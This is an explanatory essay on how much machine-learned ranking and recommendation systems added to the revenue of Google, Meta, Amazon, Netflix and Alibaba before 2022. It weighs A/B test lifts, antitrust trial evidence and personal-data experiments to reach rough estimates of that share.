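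Watch time is an imperfect goal too, because a person can watch a video to the end and still regret it. YouTube says it considers whether people choose to watch a video, how long they stay, and whether they enjoy it, as judged by likes, dislikes and surveys. It also recommends videos less often if they come close to breaking its rules. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) summarizes a later design by Google researchers that has separate goals for engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and for satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. As with ads, position affects clicks and the system's own choices shape its training data, so this design also tries to keep the model from learning to repeat its own rankings.

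### Combining several predictions in a feed

Once a system predicts several responses, somebody has to decide how much each of them counts. A social media feed usually does this with a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

This resembles the formula for ranking ads, with the weight in place of the advertiser's bid. Machine learning estimates the probabilities, but managers choose the weights.

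Facebook changed its weights in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between people over public posts from businesses and the media. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported the new point values, citing internal documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty.

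Two invented posts show the effect. The probabilities are the same in both scoring columns.

| Post | Like | Plain reshare | Substantial comment | Score if every action counts as 1 | Score with the 2018 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo from a cousin | 10% | 0% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Viral video | 20% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The viral video ranks first with equal weights, but the cousin's photo ranks first with the 2018 points. Facebook could therefore rearrange the feeds of more than a billion people without making any prediction more accurate, so a change in its revenue after such a decision is weak evidence about its models. The company was also willing to give up some viewing time. It began showing fewer viral videos late in 2017, and Zuckerberg told investors that changes like this had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two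 minutes per daily user. The 2018 weights also had an unintended effect. According to the Journal, Facebook's staff warned that the points for comments and reshares favored posts that made people angry.

### Hand-tuned and learned signals in Google Search

Google's early search engine looked for pages with matching words, according to Google's *How AI powers great search results*. Engineers then added signals, which are numbers that describe a page or how well it fits a query. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* describes a relevance score that combines three of them: links from other pages, the words on the page, and how long users stay on the page before returning to the results. A separate score estimates the page's quality, partly from PageRank, Google's original measure of how many important pages link to it.

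Engineers tuned most of these signals by hand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of notes from its antitrust case against Google, describes how an engineer looks at data, picks a curve such as a sigmoid (the S-shaped function that logistic regression also uses), and works out where the threshold should be. If pages with links from 50 other sites are usually much better than pages with links from five, but 5,000 links are hardly better than 500, the engineer would choose a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. Data shape the result, but a person chooses the form of each signal and can analyze and adjust it when something goes wrong.

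Google also learned from users' clicks without much machine learning. A system called Navboost, which dates from 2005 or earlier, records how often people clicked on each page after each query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, said it was not a machine-learning system but "just a big table," according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*. In slides for an internal research meeting in April 2015, which later became a trial exhibit, Google (2023) described ranking options by how many people had already chosen them, and called this simple count "one of the strongest signals" for much of its search and ads ranking. The film averages in the Netflix contest were powerful for the same reason.

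Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified about the history of ranking on 18 October 2023 in the antitrust trial *United States of America, et al., versus Google, LLC* (2023). Fortune (2023) reports his account that Google declined for years to use AI in search because it believed that people should build and understand its ranking systems. Google launched RankBrain, its first deep learning system in search, in 2015. RankBrain relates the words of a query to concepts, so it can work out that a search about the "consumer at the highest level of a food chain" means an apex predator, not a shopper. Search Engine Land's *Meet RankBrain* reports that RankBrain handled a "very large fraction" of searches but did not replace the rest of the algorithm.

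In 2018 Google added neural matching, which compares the overall meaning of a query with that of a page and helps to find pages that share few words with the query. In October 2019 it added BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words around it. For the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", earlier software had mostly ignored "for someone" and returned general advice on filling prescriptions, whereas BERT could recognize that the user wanted to collect another person's medicine. At launch, BERT helped with one in ten English searches in the United States, according to The Express Tribune's *Google search gets smarter so queries don't have to* (2019). A year later, Google said that it used BERT in almost every English query. When Google uses BERT to rank pages, the system is called DeepRank, and DeepRank took over much of RankBrain's work, according to Search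 Engine Land's *How Google Search uses AI*.

Google's ranking of unpaid results therefore came to rely substantially on machine learning between 2015 and 2020, and the larger change was probably BERT, toward the end of that period. *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How* (Abril, 2019) reports that Nayak called BERT the "single, biggest, most positive change" of the previous five years, which include the launch of RankBrain. Nayak was promoting a new product, but BERT's rapid spread to nearly all English queries fits his claim.

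Even after that, learned signals supplemented the older ones. Kim said in 2025 that almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank was still hand-crafted. Nayak estimated that there were "maybe over a hundred" signals in total, and Search Engine Land reports from his testimony that Navboost narrows down the pages before the machine-learned systems examine them. According to other notes that the U.S. Department of Justice filed as an exhibit, Google got better results by combining traditional and learned signals.

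At the trial, the Justice Department said that rivals could not match Google without comparable data on user behavior. Google replied that its investment in people and technology mattered more, and that machine learning had made user data less important. Google's own documents weaken this reply. In an internal talk that Google (2023) had to disclose, the speaker said that RankBrain, DeepRank and a related system called RankEmbed were all built on logs of user activity. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reports from a later court document that the version of RankEmbed based on BERT learns from 70 days of search logs and from scores by human raters. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google in August 2024, found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years.

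His opinion also puts Google's search advertising revenue at nearly $47 billion in 2014, the year before RankBrain brought deep learning to its search results, and more than $146 billion in 2021. Google's search engine had therefore become dominant using hand-tuned signals, links and click counts. Revenue then grew as Google adopted learned systems, but over the same period smartphones spread and the ads themselves changed in many ways.

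Google used machine learning earlier in advertising, by 2013 at the latest. An ad auction needs accurate click probabilities, while search results only need to be in a good order. According to the Justice Department's notes, Google also avoids ranking pages by predicted clicks alone, because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether users got what they wanted.

### How a better order earns money

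On a site that lives on advertising, better recommendations earn money mostly by keeping people there longer. YouTube, which gets most of its revenue from ads, can show more of them to people who stay longer. Suppose a million users each watch for half an hour a day and see six ads an hour. That makes 3 million ad views, worth $30,000 a day at $10 per thousand. If better recommendations raise viewing time by 2%, the site earns another $600 a day, as long as the price of an ad stays the same. If advertisers have fixed budgets, the extra ad space may lower the price and offset some of that gain.

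A shop earns money when a recommendation leads to a purchase. The gain is smaller than the sales that follow clicks on recommended products, because some of those customers would have found the product anyway or bought a similar one.

If 2.5% of a subscription service's customers cancel each month, the average customer stays for 40 months and pays $600 at $15 a month. If better recommendations reduce cancellations to 2.4%, the average customer pays $625. It is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from recommendations, since customers also leave over the price or the choice of films.

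Google earns nothing when a user clicks on an unpaid search result. Good results make money indirectly, because they bring people back to search again, and some of those searches show ads. According to the internal talk about logs, technology from search ranking also spread to Google's advertising, YouTube and its app store.

All these routes depend on data as well as algorithms. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Communications of the ACM that "with great data, you can make great recommendations surprisingly easily". His example is TikTok, where people watch many short videos in a long session and the software chooses most of them, so the company quickly learns what each person likes. He expects eBay's recommendations to be worse, however good its engineers are, because few people shop there every day and what they buy on one visit often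 has little to do with what they buy on the next.

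## How much did machine learning add when it was tested?

A company can measure how much a better system adds to its revenue by giving some users a cruder one and comparing the results. In this experiment, called an A/B test, the company assigns users at random to two versions of a product. If a million users see version A and bring in $100,000, and another million see version B and bring in $103,000, version B has a lift of 3%. Because the assignment is random, differences in age or taste average out, and a gap too large to be random variation must come from the versions themselves.

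A lift means little without a known baseline. Most published tests compare a new model with the one it is about to replace, and the gains are usually a few percent. When a test removes personalization, a page can lose four fifths of its sales.

### A new model against the old one

*Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) describes a test on Google Play, an app store with over a billion active users and over a million apps. The store had been ranking apps with logistic regression, the one-layer method that Google also used for ads. Engineers had added many combinations of features by hand, such as whether a user who had installed Netflix was now looking at Pandora. A neural network with embeddings can also make predictions for pairs that never occurred in the data, though it sometimes recommends irrelevant apps to people with narrow tastes. Cheng and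 colleagues trained such a network together with a logistic regression and added their outputs.

For three weeks, 1% of users got the old model, which didn't use deep learning, another 1% got the neural network alone, and another 1% got the two combined. Compared with the old model, the neural network raised the rate of app installations from the store's main page by 2.9%, and the combination raised it by 3.9%. This test isolates the contribution of deep learning better than most published tests, because all three models used the same features and Google's engineers had already optimized the old one heavily.

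The engineers had also compared the models on recorded data using AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success (here, a showing that led to an installation) than to a randomly chosen failure. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The old model scored 0.726, the neural network alone 0.722 and the combination 0.728. The neural network alone was therefore slightly worse than the old model on recorded data, although it beat it by 2.9% with real users. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because recorded data are fixed, whereas a live system can make new recommendations and learn from the responses. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* reports a gain of over 3% from adding decision trees, but this is a gain in prediction and does not translate directly into a gain in revenue.

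Alibaba's older model already used deep learning. It compressed everything a shopper had looked at into one list of numbers, which stayed the same for every ad. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, replaced it with a model that recomputes the list for each ad. If the ad is for a handbag, a leather handbag that the shopper viewed last week counts for more than a children's coat. In a live test of almost a month in May and June 2017, the new model raised the click-through rate by up to 10.0% and revenue per thousand views by up to 3.8%.

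Clicks rose 10.0% and revenue rose 3.8%, so the average click earned about 5.6% less (1.038 ÷ 1.10 = 0.944). This may be partly because Alibaba ranked ads by the bid times the predicted CTR raised to a power greater than one, which favors ads that people click on over ads that bid high. Suppose one ad bids $2.00 with a CTR of 1% and another bids $0.30 with a CTR of 5%. Under the ordinary rule, the first ad wins because its eCPM is $20 against $15. In a second-price auction, it earns the seller $15 per thousand views from 10 clicks. With a power of 1.5, the second ad wins and brings 50 clicks but earns only $8.94. A firm can therefore take the benefit of better predictions partly in clicks and partly in revenue, so neither percentage alone measures how much better the model was.

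Similar tests appear in *Deep Interest Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2018), on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao; in *FINT* (2021), on the Chinese video app iQiYi; and in *Deep Context Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2023).

| Source | Older model in the comparison | Length of test | Change in CTR | Change in revenue per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
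| Zhou and colleagues | Alibaba's previous deep model | Almost a month | up to +10.0% | up to +3.8% |
| *Deep Interest Evolution Network* | A base model | Five weeks | +20.7% | +17.1% |
| *FINT* | Wide & Deep | Almost a month | up to +2.92% | up to +3.18% |
| *Deep Context Interest Network* | Deep Interest Network | Two weeks | +1.5% | +1.5% |

The Taobao result is much larger than the others, and the choice of baseline may explain some of the difference. The test compared the new model with a base model, not with Deep Interest Network, which Alibaba was by then using for most of its traffic. If the base model was the design that Deep Interest Network had beaten the year before, Alibaba already had part of the 17.1% lift. Lifts from different papers can be multiplied to get a total only if each test used the previous test's new model as its baseline.

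Gains also vary within a single company. At iQiYi, revenue rose by 1.5% for ads that play before or after a video and by 4.8% for ads in the feed of long videos.

### Why published lifts are probably too high

Zhou and colleagues, *Deep Interest Evolution Network* and *FINT* all report that the company went on to use the new model for its main traffic. Models that fail a live test rarely appear in papers, so the published lifts come mostly from models that succeeded. Chance also inflates some of these lifts. Suppose a firm tests ten variants that are no better or worse than its current model, and random variation typically moves each measured lift by one percentage point up or down. On average, the highest of the ten measured lifts will be about 1.5%.

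*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes this problem. Netflix usually tested five to ten variants of an algorithm at once. Sometimes more members in one group kept their subscriptions, by a statistically significant margin, although they watched no more than other members. When Netflix repeated such tests, the gain usually disappeared. If a company publishes a single test of one or two months without repeating it, readers cannot tell whether the gain would have survived a repeat.

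Netflix also found that people react to change itself. Existing members may play titles they had never noticed simply because a new algorithm displays different ones, which looks like an improvement but may not last. Netflix therefore preferred to test on new members, and it ran its tests for two to six months.

A more basic difficulty is that improving one page can take activity from others. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that Netflix had several clear wins every year, more tests in which members watched more without staying subscribed longer, and still more in which members only made more use of the part of the product that had changed. Some of that added use replaced viewing elsewhere on Netflix. The Google Play figure of 3.9% covers installations from the store's main page, and some of those users might otherwise have found the same app by searching.

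Tests of ads have a similar weakness, because the same advertisers' budgets pay for the ads shown to both groups. Suppose a site's advertisers will spend exactly $1,000 a day in total, and the site tests a better model on half of its users. That half clicks more and uses up budgets faster, so it brings in $515 and the other half brings in $485, a measured lift of 6.2%. When the site gives the better model to everyone, it still earns $1,000. Real budgets are less rigid, because advertisers who get more sales per dollar often spend more, so the permanent gain probably lies between zero and the measured lift.

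These lifts are all measured before subtracting the cost of running a larger model. Alibaba's system had to score hundreds of ads for each visitor in under 10 milliseconds, with more than a million users arriving per second at peak, and its engineers doubled the capacity of each machine to manage it. Google trained its app-store model on more than 500 billion examples. A 3% lift would easily cover such costs for a firm with billions in revenue, but a smaller firm might lose money on the same improvement.

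### Netflix's billion dollars

The most famous figure for the value of recommendations is an estimate by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, and did not come from an A/B test. They thought personalization and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year by keeping members who would otherwise have cancelled and whom Netflix would have had to replace. Netflix had more than 65 million members at the time, so $1 billion is about $15 per member per year.

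They do not show how they calculated the billion dollars a year, but a rough check is possible. They write that over years of work on recommendations, Netflix cut its monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points, to the low single digits. With 65 million members, each point is 650,000 cancellations a month, or 7.8 million a year. If the rate fell by two points, Netflix avoided 15.6 million cancellations a year, and a billion dollars is about $64 for each. That is about half a year's subscription at $10 a month, so the figure is reasonable if recommendations caused the whole reduction.

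It is much less certain whether Netflix's recommendations kept people subscribed. Over the same years, Netflix moved from mailing DVDs to streaming video and began commissioning its own series, and either change could have persuaded people to stay. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report that the recommender system influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours people streamed, while search accounted for the rest. This percentage measures how people found what they watched. Without recommendations, many of them would have searched for something else and kept paying.

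Netflix could in principle have measured the effect on cancellations directly, but detecting small effects takes very large tests. If half of the members in a test stay subscribed and each group has 2 million people, the random error in the difference between the groups is about 0.05 percentage points, so Netflix could reliably detect only differences of about 0.1 points or more. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that even a 0.1-point change took a very meaningful improvement to the product. Netflix therefore relied heavily on viewing time, which was strongly correlated with staying subscribed.

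Ten years later, economists and Netflix employees studied the question with a statistical model of how viewers choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's current system with matrix factorization, the method that did well in the Netflix Prize, would cut viewing by 4%, and that replacing it with a list ranked by popularity would cut viewing by 12%. Most of the gain comes from matching titles to the right people, and little from simply showing a title on the screen. Moderately popular titles benefit most, since viewers find big hits anyway and very obscure titles appeal to few people.

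These estimates come from a model, not from an experiment in which Netflix gave a large group of members a popularity list for a year. The economists did have good data, though. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, Netflix routinely randomizes elements of its homepage, and the researchers used viewers' choices under these different conditions to train and check the model. Five of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and another had been a paid contractor, so they had some interest in a high estimate.

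If viewing under Netflix's current system is 100, it would be 96 with matrix factorization and 88 with a popularity list. Matrix factorization, which was well established before deep learning was used for recommendation, accounts for 8 of the 12 points. All of Netflix's later work, including deep learning, accounts for the other 4.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) treats the older estimate of a billion dollars as the value of moving from a popularity list to matrix factorization, and calls the economic effect of the later 4% comparable. A smaller percentage can be worth as much money in a larger company. But a 4% loss of viewing does not mean a 4% loss of revenue, because a subscriber who watches on fewer days usually pays the same fee.

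### Alibaba without personal data

In a trial on a summer day in 2019 without major promotions, Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose homepage products for half of 555,800 customers. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (USC Marshall, 2023), by Tianshu Sun and his co-authors, describes the results of using the same software with and without that data. For the control group, the software used customers' age, sex and other characteristics, along with everything they had looked at, clicked on and bought. For the other half, it could use only facts about products and merchants, so it showed them whatever was popular.

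CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun now works, reports that the click-through rate on the recommended products fell by 75.3% and the value of sales from them by 81.1%. Customers also scrolled through 33.6% fewer products. The homepage displayed about 280,000 different products, down from 4 million, and the top 1,000 took up 90% of the places. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales, and leading sellers lost 79%.

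*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined what the same customers typed into the search bar. Customers without personalized recommendations bought 1.106 less per person from the homepage (0.257 instead of 1.363, in the paper's units) but 0.584 more through search, which made up for 52.8% of the lost homepage sales.

The 81% is easier to judge against total sales from the homepage and search. Yuan and colleagues, who measure purchases by value, report that search sales rose by 6.4%. If 0.584 is 6.4% of the original amount, customers were already buying about 9.1 each through search. The homepage and search together sold about 10.5 per customer with personal data and about 10.0 without it, a fall of about 5%.

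This 5% is a rough estimate for one day, and the long-run effect could be larger or smaller. Customers who see irrelevant products every day for months might open the app less often. But with more time, Alibaba's engineers might improve the homepage without personal data, for example by asking people what they like. The search engine worked as well as before, so the trial did not measure sales without any machine learning. The 5% is also a loss in merchants' sales, and Alibaba earns only part of those sales.

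Customers' responses also differed by type of product. Without personal data, the homepage displayed about four times as many groceries and furniture items, which suit almost anyone, and customers searched for 20% more products in those categories. It displayed 90% fewer products in categories such as clothing, and customers searched for 9% more of those. Yuan and colleagues interpret the extra clothing searches as people looking for things they already wanted, and the extra grocery searches as the result of new wants prompted by the homepage. Recommendations add little to total sales if they only save customers a search, but they can add a lot if they give customers new ideas. The trial included both kinds, and the homepage figures alone can't separate them.

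### Feeds in order of time, and lost tracking data

Guess and colleagues (2023) removed the ranking model from the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 election in the United States. These users kept the friends and pages they had chosen, but saw the newest posts first. They spent less time on both platforms, which suggests that ranking helps to hold people's attention. Their political attitudes, the main subject of the research, hardly changed. Showing posts by time is a crude rule, though, because it gives most of the feed to whoever posts most. Another simple rule, such as putting close friends first, might have kept some of the lost time.

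Advertising allows a different kind of test, because much of the data about users comes from outside the platform. A third-party cookie is a small file that lets an advertising company recognize the same browser on many websites. In 2019 Google disabled these cookies for a random share of visitors, and publishers earned about half as much from the ads shown to those visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) found a similar gap for Americans who had opted out of targeted ads. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti compared ad sales with and without cookies at one large publisher and estimated that a cookie increased revenue by only about 4%.

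Shared budgets may explain part of the disagreement. In Google's test most visitors still had cookies, so advertisers who wanted to reach known people could spend their money on those visitors and avoid the rest. If every cookie disappeared, advertisers would no longer have that option, and many would keep buying ads. A loss of half when a few visitors lack cookies is therefore compatible with a smaller loss when all of them do. Shared budgets do not explain why Marotta and colleagues found so little, since they also compared visitors with and without cookies. They studied one publisher and had to correct statistically for differences between the two groups, whereas Google assigned visitors at random.

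For advertisers, the relevant number is the cost of winning a customer. Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that this cost would rise by more than a third for the median advertiser on Meta (Facebook's parent company) if Meta could not use data about what people do on other websites and apps. In 2021 Apple cut off much of this data by requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people. Meta told investors in February 2022 that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion, compared with total revenue of about $118 billion in 2021. This was the company's own forecast, with no control group to check it against.

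Meta's loss is also larger than the loss to the whole advertising market. A clothing shop that gets fewer sales from its Instagram ads can move part of its budget to Google, Amazon or Apple's app-store ads. The shop may do slightly worse, but it still spends the money on advertising, and on Google or Amazon it is still paying for the results of machine learning.

### Separating the model from the data

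The Alibaba trial removed personal data but kept the machine learning algorithm, so the 81% fall in homepage sales does not measure how much machine learning added. Measuring that would require keeping the data and replacing the algorithm with a simple rule, such as showing each customer more products from the shops they visited yesterday. Such a rule might recover a large part of the lost sales.

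How much extra data helps also depends on the training method. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of telling Alibaba's ad model exactly which of about 600 million products each person had viewed. They measured AUC within each user's own ad history, so a score of 0.594 means that the model ranked an ad the user clicked above one the user ignored 59.4% of the time. The model scored 0.5940 without the product identities. With them, it scored only 0.5959 when trained without special precautions, because it memorized chance patterns in the training data, and 0.6031 when trained with a technique designed for such sparse data. The gain from the extra data was almost five times as large with the right technique (0.0091 instead of 0.0019), so one cannot assign a fixed part of the improvement to the data and the rest to the algorithm.

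Comparing a new model with the previous one measures its incremental value, but leaves out everything the previous model already did. The total value of modelling is what the current system adds to having no model at all, including every earlier improvement. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on recorded data, where guessing would score 0.5, logistic regression scored 0.5738, Alibaba's previous deep model 0.5970, and the complete new system 0.6083. The final step, which raised revenue by up to 3.8% in the live test, accounts for 0.0113 of the new system's 0.1083 gain over guessing. Logistic regression alone accounts for 0.0738.

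AUC does not convert into revenue at a constant rate, so these proportions are not shares of revenue. They do suggest diminishing returns, since the simplest learned model got two thirds of the way from guessing to the best system. Still, if ten successive ranking improvements each truly raise revenue by 2%, revenue ends up 22% higher than it would have been with the first model. An outsider who reads about only one of the ten tests will underestimate the company's gain from machine learning, but multiplying ten published lifts will probably overestimate it, because of luck and shared budgets.

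A proper test of machine learning's contribution would compare a modern model with a simple rule that uses the same personal data, over months and across the whole business. The Netflix estimates come closest because they cover the whole service. But a popularity list uses no personal data, so the 8-point difference between the list and matrix factorization includes both the value of knowing what each person has watched and the value of the method that learns from it.

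## How much of the large technology firms' revenue before 2022 can be credited to machine learning?

In 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT, Google had $209.5 billion in advertising revenue, according to its parent company Alphabet's annual report (2022). Meta (2022), the parent of Facebook and Instagram, reported $114.9 billion. Amazon's ad revenue was about $31 billion, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Ad Business Reaches $31B, Solidifies Position In Digital's Big 3*. Amazon first published this figure separately for the last quarter of 2021, when it was $9.7 billion (Digital Commerce 360).

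| Source of advertising income | 2021 revenue | Growth from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search, Maps, Gmail and other Google sites | $149.0 billion | 43% |
| YouTube | $28.8 billion | 46% |
| Ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps | $31.7 billion | 37% |
| Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps | $114.9 billion | 37% |
| Amazon | about $31 billion | 32% in the last quarter |
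| Total | about $355 billion | |

This total leaves out Netflix's subscriptions, the goods Amazon sells, and all the Chinese companies. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report* gives total revenue of 853 billion yuan ($134.6 billion) for the year to March 2022, but this includes much besides advertising. The marketing fees and commissions that merchants pay on its Chinese shopping sites are a closer equivalent. *Alibaba Q4 Revenue +9% YoY; Beats Forecasts*, published on the company's own news site, Alizila, puts these at 63.4 billion yuan (about $10 billion) for the first three months of 2022. ByteDance is private and publishes no annual report.

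One can credit part of the $355 billion to machine learning by counting all the revenue that passed through learned systems, estimating how much would have been lost without them, or looking at how much the firms were willing to spend on them.

### Revenue that passed through learned systems

By 2021, machine learning was involved at some point in earning nearly all of the $355 billion. Google was predicting clicks on search ads with logistic regression by 2013, and Facebook was predicting ad clicks with decision trees and logistic regression by 2014. Amazon's ad business probably worked similarly.

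Facebook had also moved to deep learning for much of this work. *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-stage process, like YouTube's, for choosing which posts to show. A quick method, such as logistic regression or a small neural network, first reduced thousands of relevant posts by orders of magnitude. Larger neural networks then ranked the rest by predicted clicks.

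The total sales or views that pass through a system are a poor measure of what it adds, because they include customers who would have found something to buy or watch anyway. Gupta and colleagues repeat an outside estimate that recommendations drove up to 35% of Amazon's revenue, along with estimates of up to 75% of the films watched on Netflix and 60% of the videos watched on YouTube. These percentages have this weakness, as does Netflix's own 80%. If a shop that makes 35% of its sales through recommendations stopped personalizing them, with the same results as in Alibaba's 2019 trial, it would lose 81% of those sales, or 28% of its total. Customers would make up for a little more than half of that loss by searching, so the net loss would be about 13% of total sales.

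The $355 billion also includes $45.6 billion that Google paid to partners in 2021, according to Alphabet. These partners were owners of sites where Google placed ads and companies that sent it searches, such as browser makers and phone companies. Subtracting these payments leaves about $310 billion for the three firms.

### Users, phones and what people type

Google's revenue from ads on search and its other sites grew by $44.9 billion in 2021. Alphabet attributes this to more searches, mostly on phones, higher spending by advertisers, and improvements in "ad formats and delivery". It also says the pandemic had held down revenue in 2020. Machine learning would come under delivery, but Alphabet's report doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

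The pandemic shows how much the other causes matter. In March 2020, people searched more, yet Google's ad revenue fell below its level of a year earlier. Alphabet says that searches had shifted to less commercial topics and advertisers had cut their spending. Google's click predictors had not become worse. A year later, when advertisers returned, revenue grew by more than 40%, far more than we would expect from any published test of a new model.

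Another advantage of search, unrelated to prediction, is that people type what they want. Someone who searches for "dog food" has done most of the targeting for the advertiser. YouTube has the same owner and access to the same engineers, and it depends much more on learned recommendations, but its ads brought in only a fifth as much as those on search and Google's other sites. Alphabet says that YouTube ads earn at a lower rate than traditional search ads. Similarly, Meta warned investors in February 2022 that people were spending more time on Reels, its short-video format, which earned less than its older feeds. Software chooses most of what people see in a short-video feed, so this suggests that revenue doesn't simply follow the amount of machine learning in a product. But Reels was also new, and new formats usually take time to earn money.

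People join a social network because their friends are on it, so Facebook did not need better predictions to get most of its users. Advertisers follow users, and a rival with better models but no users would have earned nothing. On an average day in December 2021, 2.82 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps, and its advertising brought in about $41 per daily user that year.

Meta showed 10% more ads in 2021 than in 2020 and charged 24% more for each, which together account for the 37% growth in its ad revenue to within rounding (1.10 × 1.24 = 1.364). An 8% rise in daily users explains most of the additional ads. The higher price is harder to explain, because an advertiser bids more when better predictions bring it more sales per ad, but also when business is good or more rivals want the same space. By the last quarter, the price was only 6% higher than a year before. Of the troubles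 Meta expected in the following quarter, only Apple's tracking change had much to do with prediction. The others were a comparison with unusually strong demand a year earlier, and inflation and supply problems that were squeezing advertisers' budgets.

Alibaba's engineers published some of the largest gains from new models, but Alizila reports that the company's revenue from merchants in early 2022 was flat compared with a year earlier. Better models can raise revenue above what it would otherwise have been even when total revenue doesn't grow.

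These causes multiply each other, so their shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose a firm earns $100, then doubles its users and improves its predictions enough to earn 20% more from each user, so that it now earns $240. Without the better predictions it would earn $200, so they are worth $40. Without the new users it would earn $120, so the users are worth $120. The two add up to $160, although revenue rose by only $140, because $20 of the increase required both changes and is counted twice. The value of an improvement also depends on the size of the firm. A 4% gain is worth more than $8 billion a year to Google's ad business and a little over $1 billion to Amazon's, even if the two models are equally good.

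### Market power and the price of an ad

Google could also raise its prices without improving its predictions. In August 2024, Judge Mehta ruled in the government's antitrust case that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search and in the text ads beside the results. He relied partly on evidence that Google had raised the price of text ads by changing its auction and had not lost advertisers as a result. According to trial testimony, individual increases were roughly 5 to 15%.

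One of these changes, which Google called squashing, raised the runner-up's score and therefore the price the winner paid. In the earlier example, ad B won with an eCPM of $25 against ad A's $20 and paid $0.40 a click. If Google multiplies A's score by 1.15, A's eCPM becomes $23. B still wins and gets the same 50 clicks per thousand views, but it pays $0.46 for each, so Google earns $23 instead of $20. Another change, introduced in 2019, sometimes swapped two ads with similar scores, which gave advertisers a reason to bid more to keep their position.

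If a 10% increase in the price of a click applied to all of Google's revenue from search and its other sites, and the number of clicks stayed the same, it would account for $13.5 billion of the $149 billion earned in a year. That is as much as some estimates of what deep learning added to the ad business of all three firms. Alphabet reports that the average price of a click rose by 15% in 2021 and attributes this to factors including changes in the mix of devices and countries, more spending by advertisers and "ongoing product changes". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the effect of those product changes came from better prediction and how much from changes to the auction's rules.

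Market power and machine learning also support each other. Google paid companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine in their browsers, and Judge Mehta found that these contracts protected its monopoly. The contracts also brought Google more searches, which gave it data to train its models. Some of the credit for the models' accuracy therefore belongs to the contracts.

### What would have disappeared without machine learning

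A technology's contribution to a firm's revenue is the firm's actual revenue minus its counterfactual revenue, which is what it would have earned without the technology. Dividing the measured gain by revenue with the new model gives the contribution as a share of actual revenue. If a new model raises revenue by 17.1%, from $100 to $117.10, its contribution is 17.1 ÷ 117.1, or 14.6%.

The table covers two counterfactuals. In one, the firms use only older kinds of machine learning, such as logistic regression. In the other, they can no longer personalize. For each, the table applies a low and a high published result to the whole $355 billion.

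| What the firms do without | Result behind the estimate | Share of revenue lost | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (low) | Google Play's 3.9% rise in app installations | 3.8% | $13 billion |
| Deep learning (high) | Taobao's 17.1% rise in ad revenue per view | 14.6% | $52 billion |
| Personal data (low) | Alibaba's estimated fall in total sales without personal data | 5% | $18 billion |
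| Personal data (high) | Google's test of disabling third-party cookies | 50% | $178 billion |

None of these experiments measured exactly what the table is meant to show. The Google Play figure covers app installations, not ad revenue. The Taobao result depends on an uncertain baseline, but it can represent several successive improvements, since four gains of 4% also compound to about 17%. The tests in the last two rows removed data but left the software in place.

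The $178 billion is almost certainly too high, because advertisers in the cookie test could shift their budgets to other visitors. The $18 billion is probably too low, because it comes from a one-day trial that left Alibaba's search engine intact. Meta expected to lose the equivalent of 8.5% of its 2021 revenue from Apple's tracking change alone, though it could still use data on everything people did on its own apps. A reasonable guess is that all machine learning, including the older kind, accounted for 10 to 30% of the three firms' advertising revenue in 2021, or $36 billion to $107 billion. This guess is based on scattered evidence and could easily be wrong.

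This guess depends heavily on the baseline, which is that without machine learning the firms would still count clicks for each ad and multiply the click rate by the bid, as Google did in 2002. The loss would be larger if they had to rank ads by bid alone, but they would still have an ad business, since Yahoo ran a large one that way.

Adding up separate estimates for each firm would overstate the total. Suppose two firms earn $100 each. If only one of them had no machine learning, it would lose $30, of which $25 would move to its rival and $5 would leave the market. Adding that loss for each firm gives $60. But if neither firm had machine learning, advertisers would have nowhere better to go, and the two firms would lose only about $10 in total. The guess of 10 to 30% is for the case where all three firms have no machine learning.

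Experiments that last a few weeks, however, miss gains that take years to build up. If better recommendations keep people on YouTube a little longer each year, the company collects more data, attracts more advertisers and can pay for more videos, which brings in more people. Over ten years, the effect might be larger than any single test suggests, though it might be small if rivals improve just as fast.

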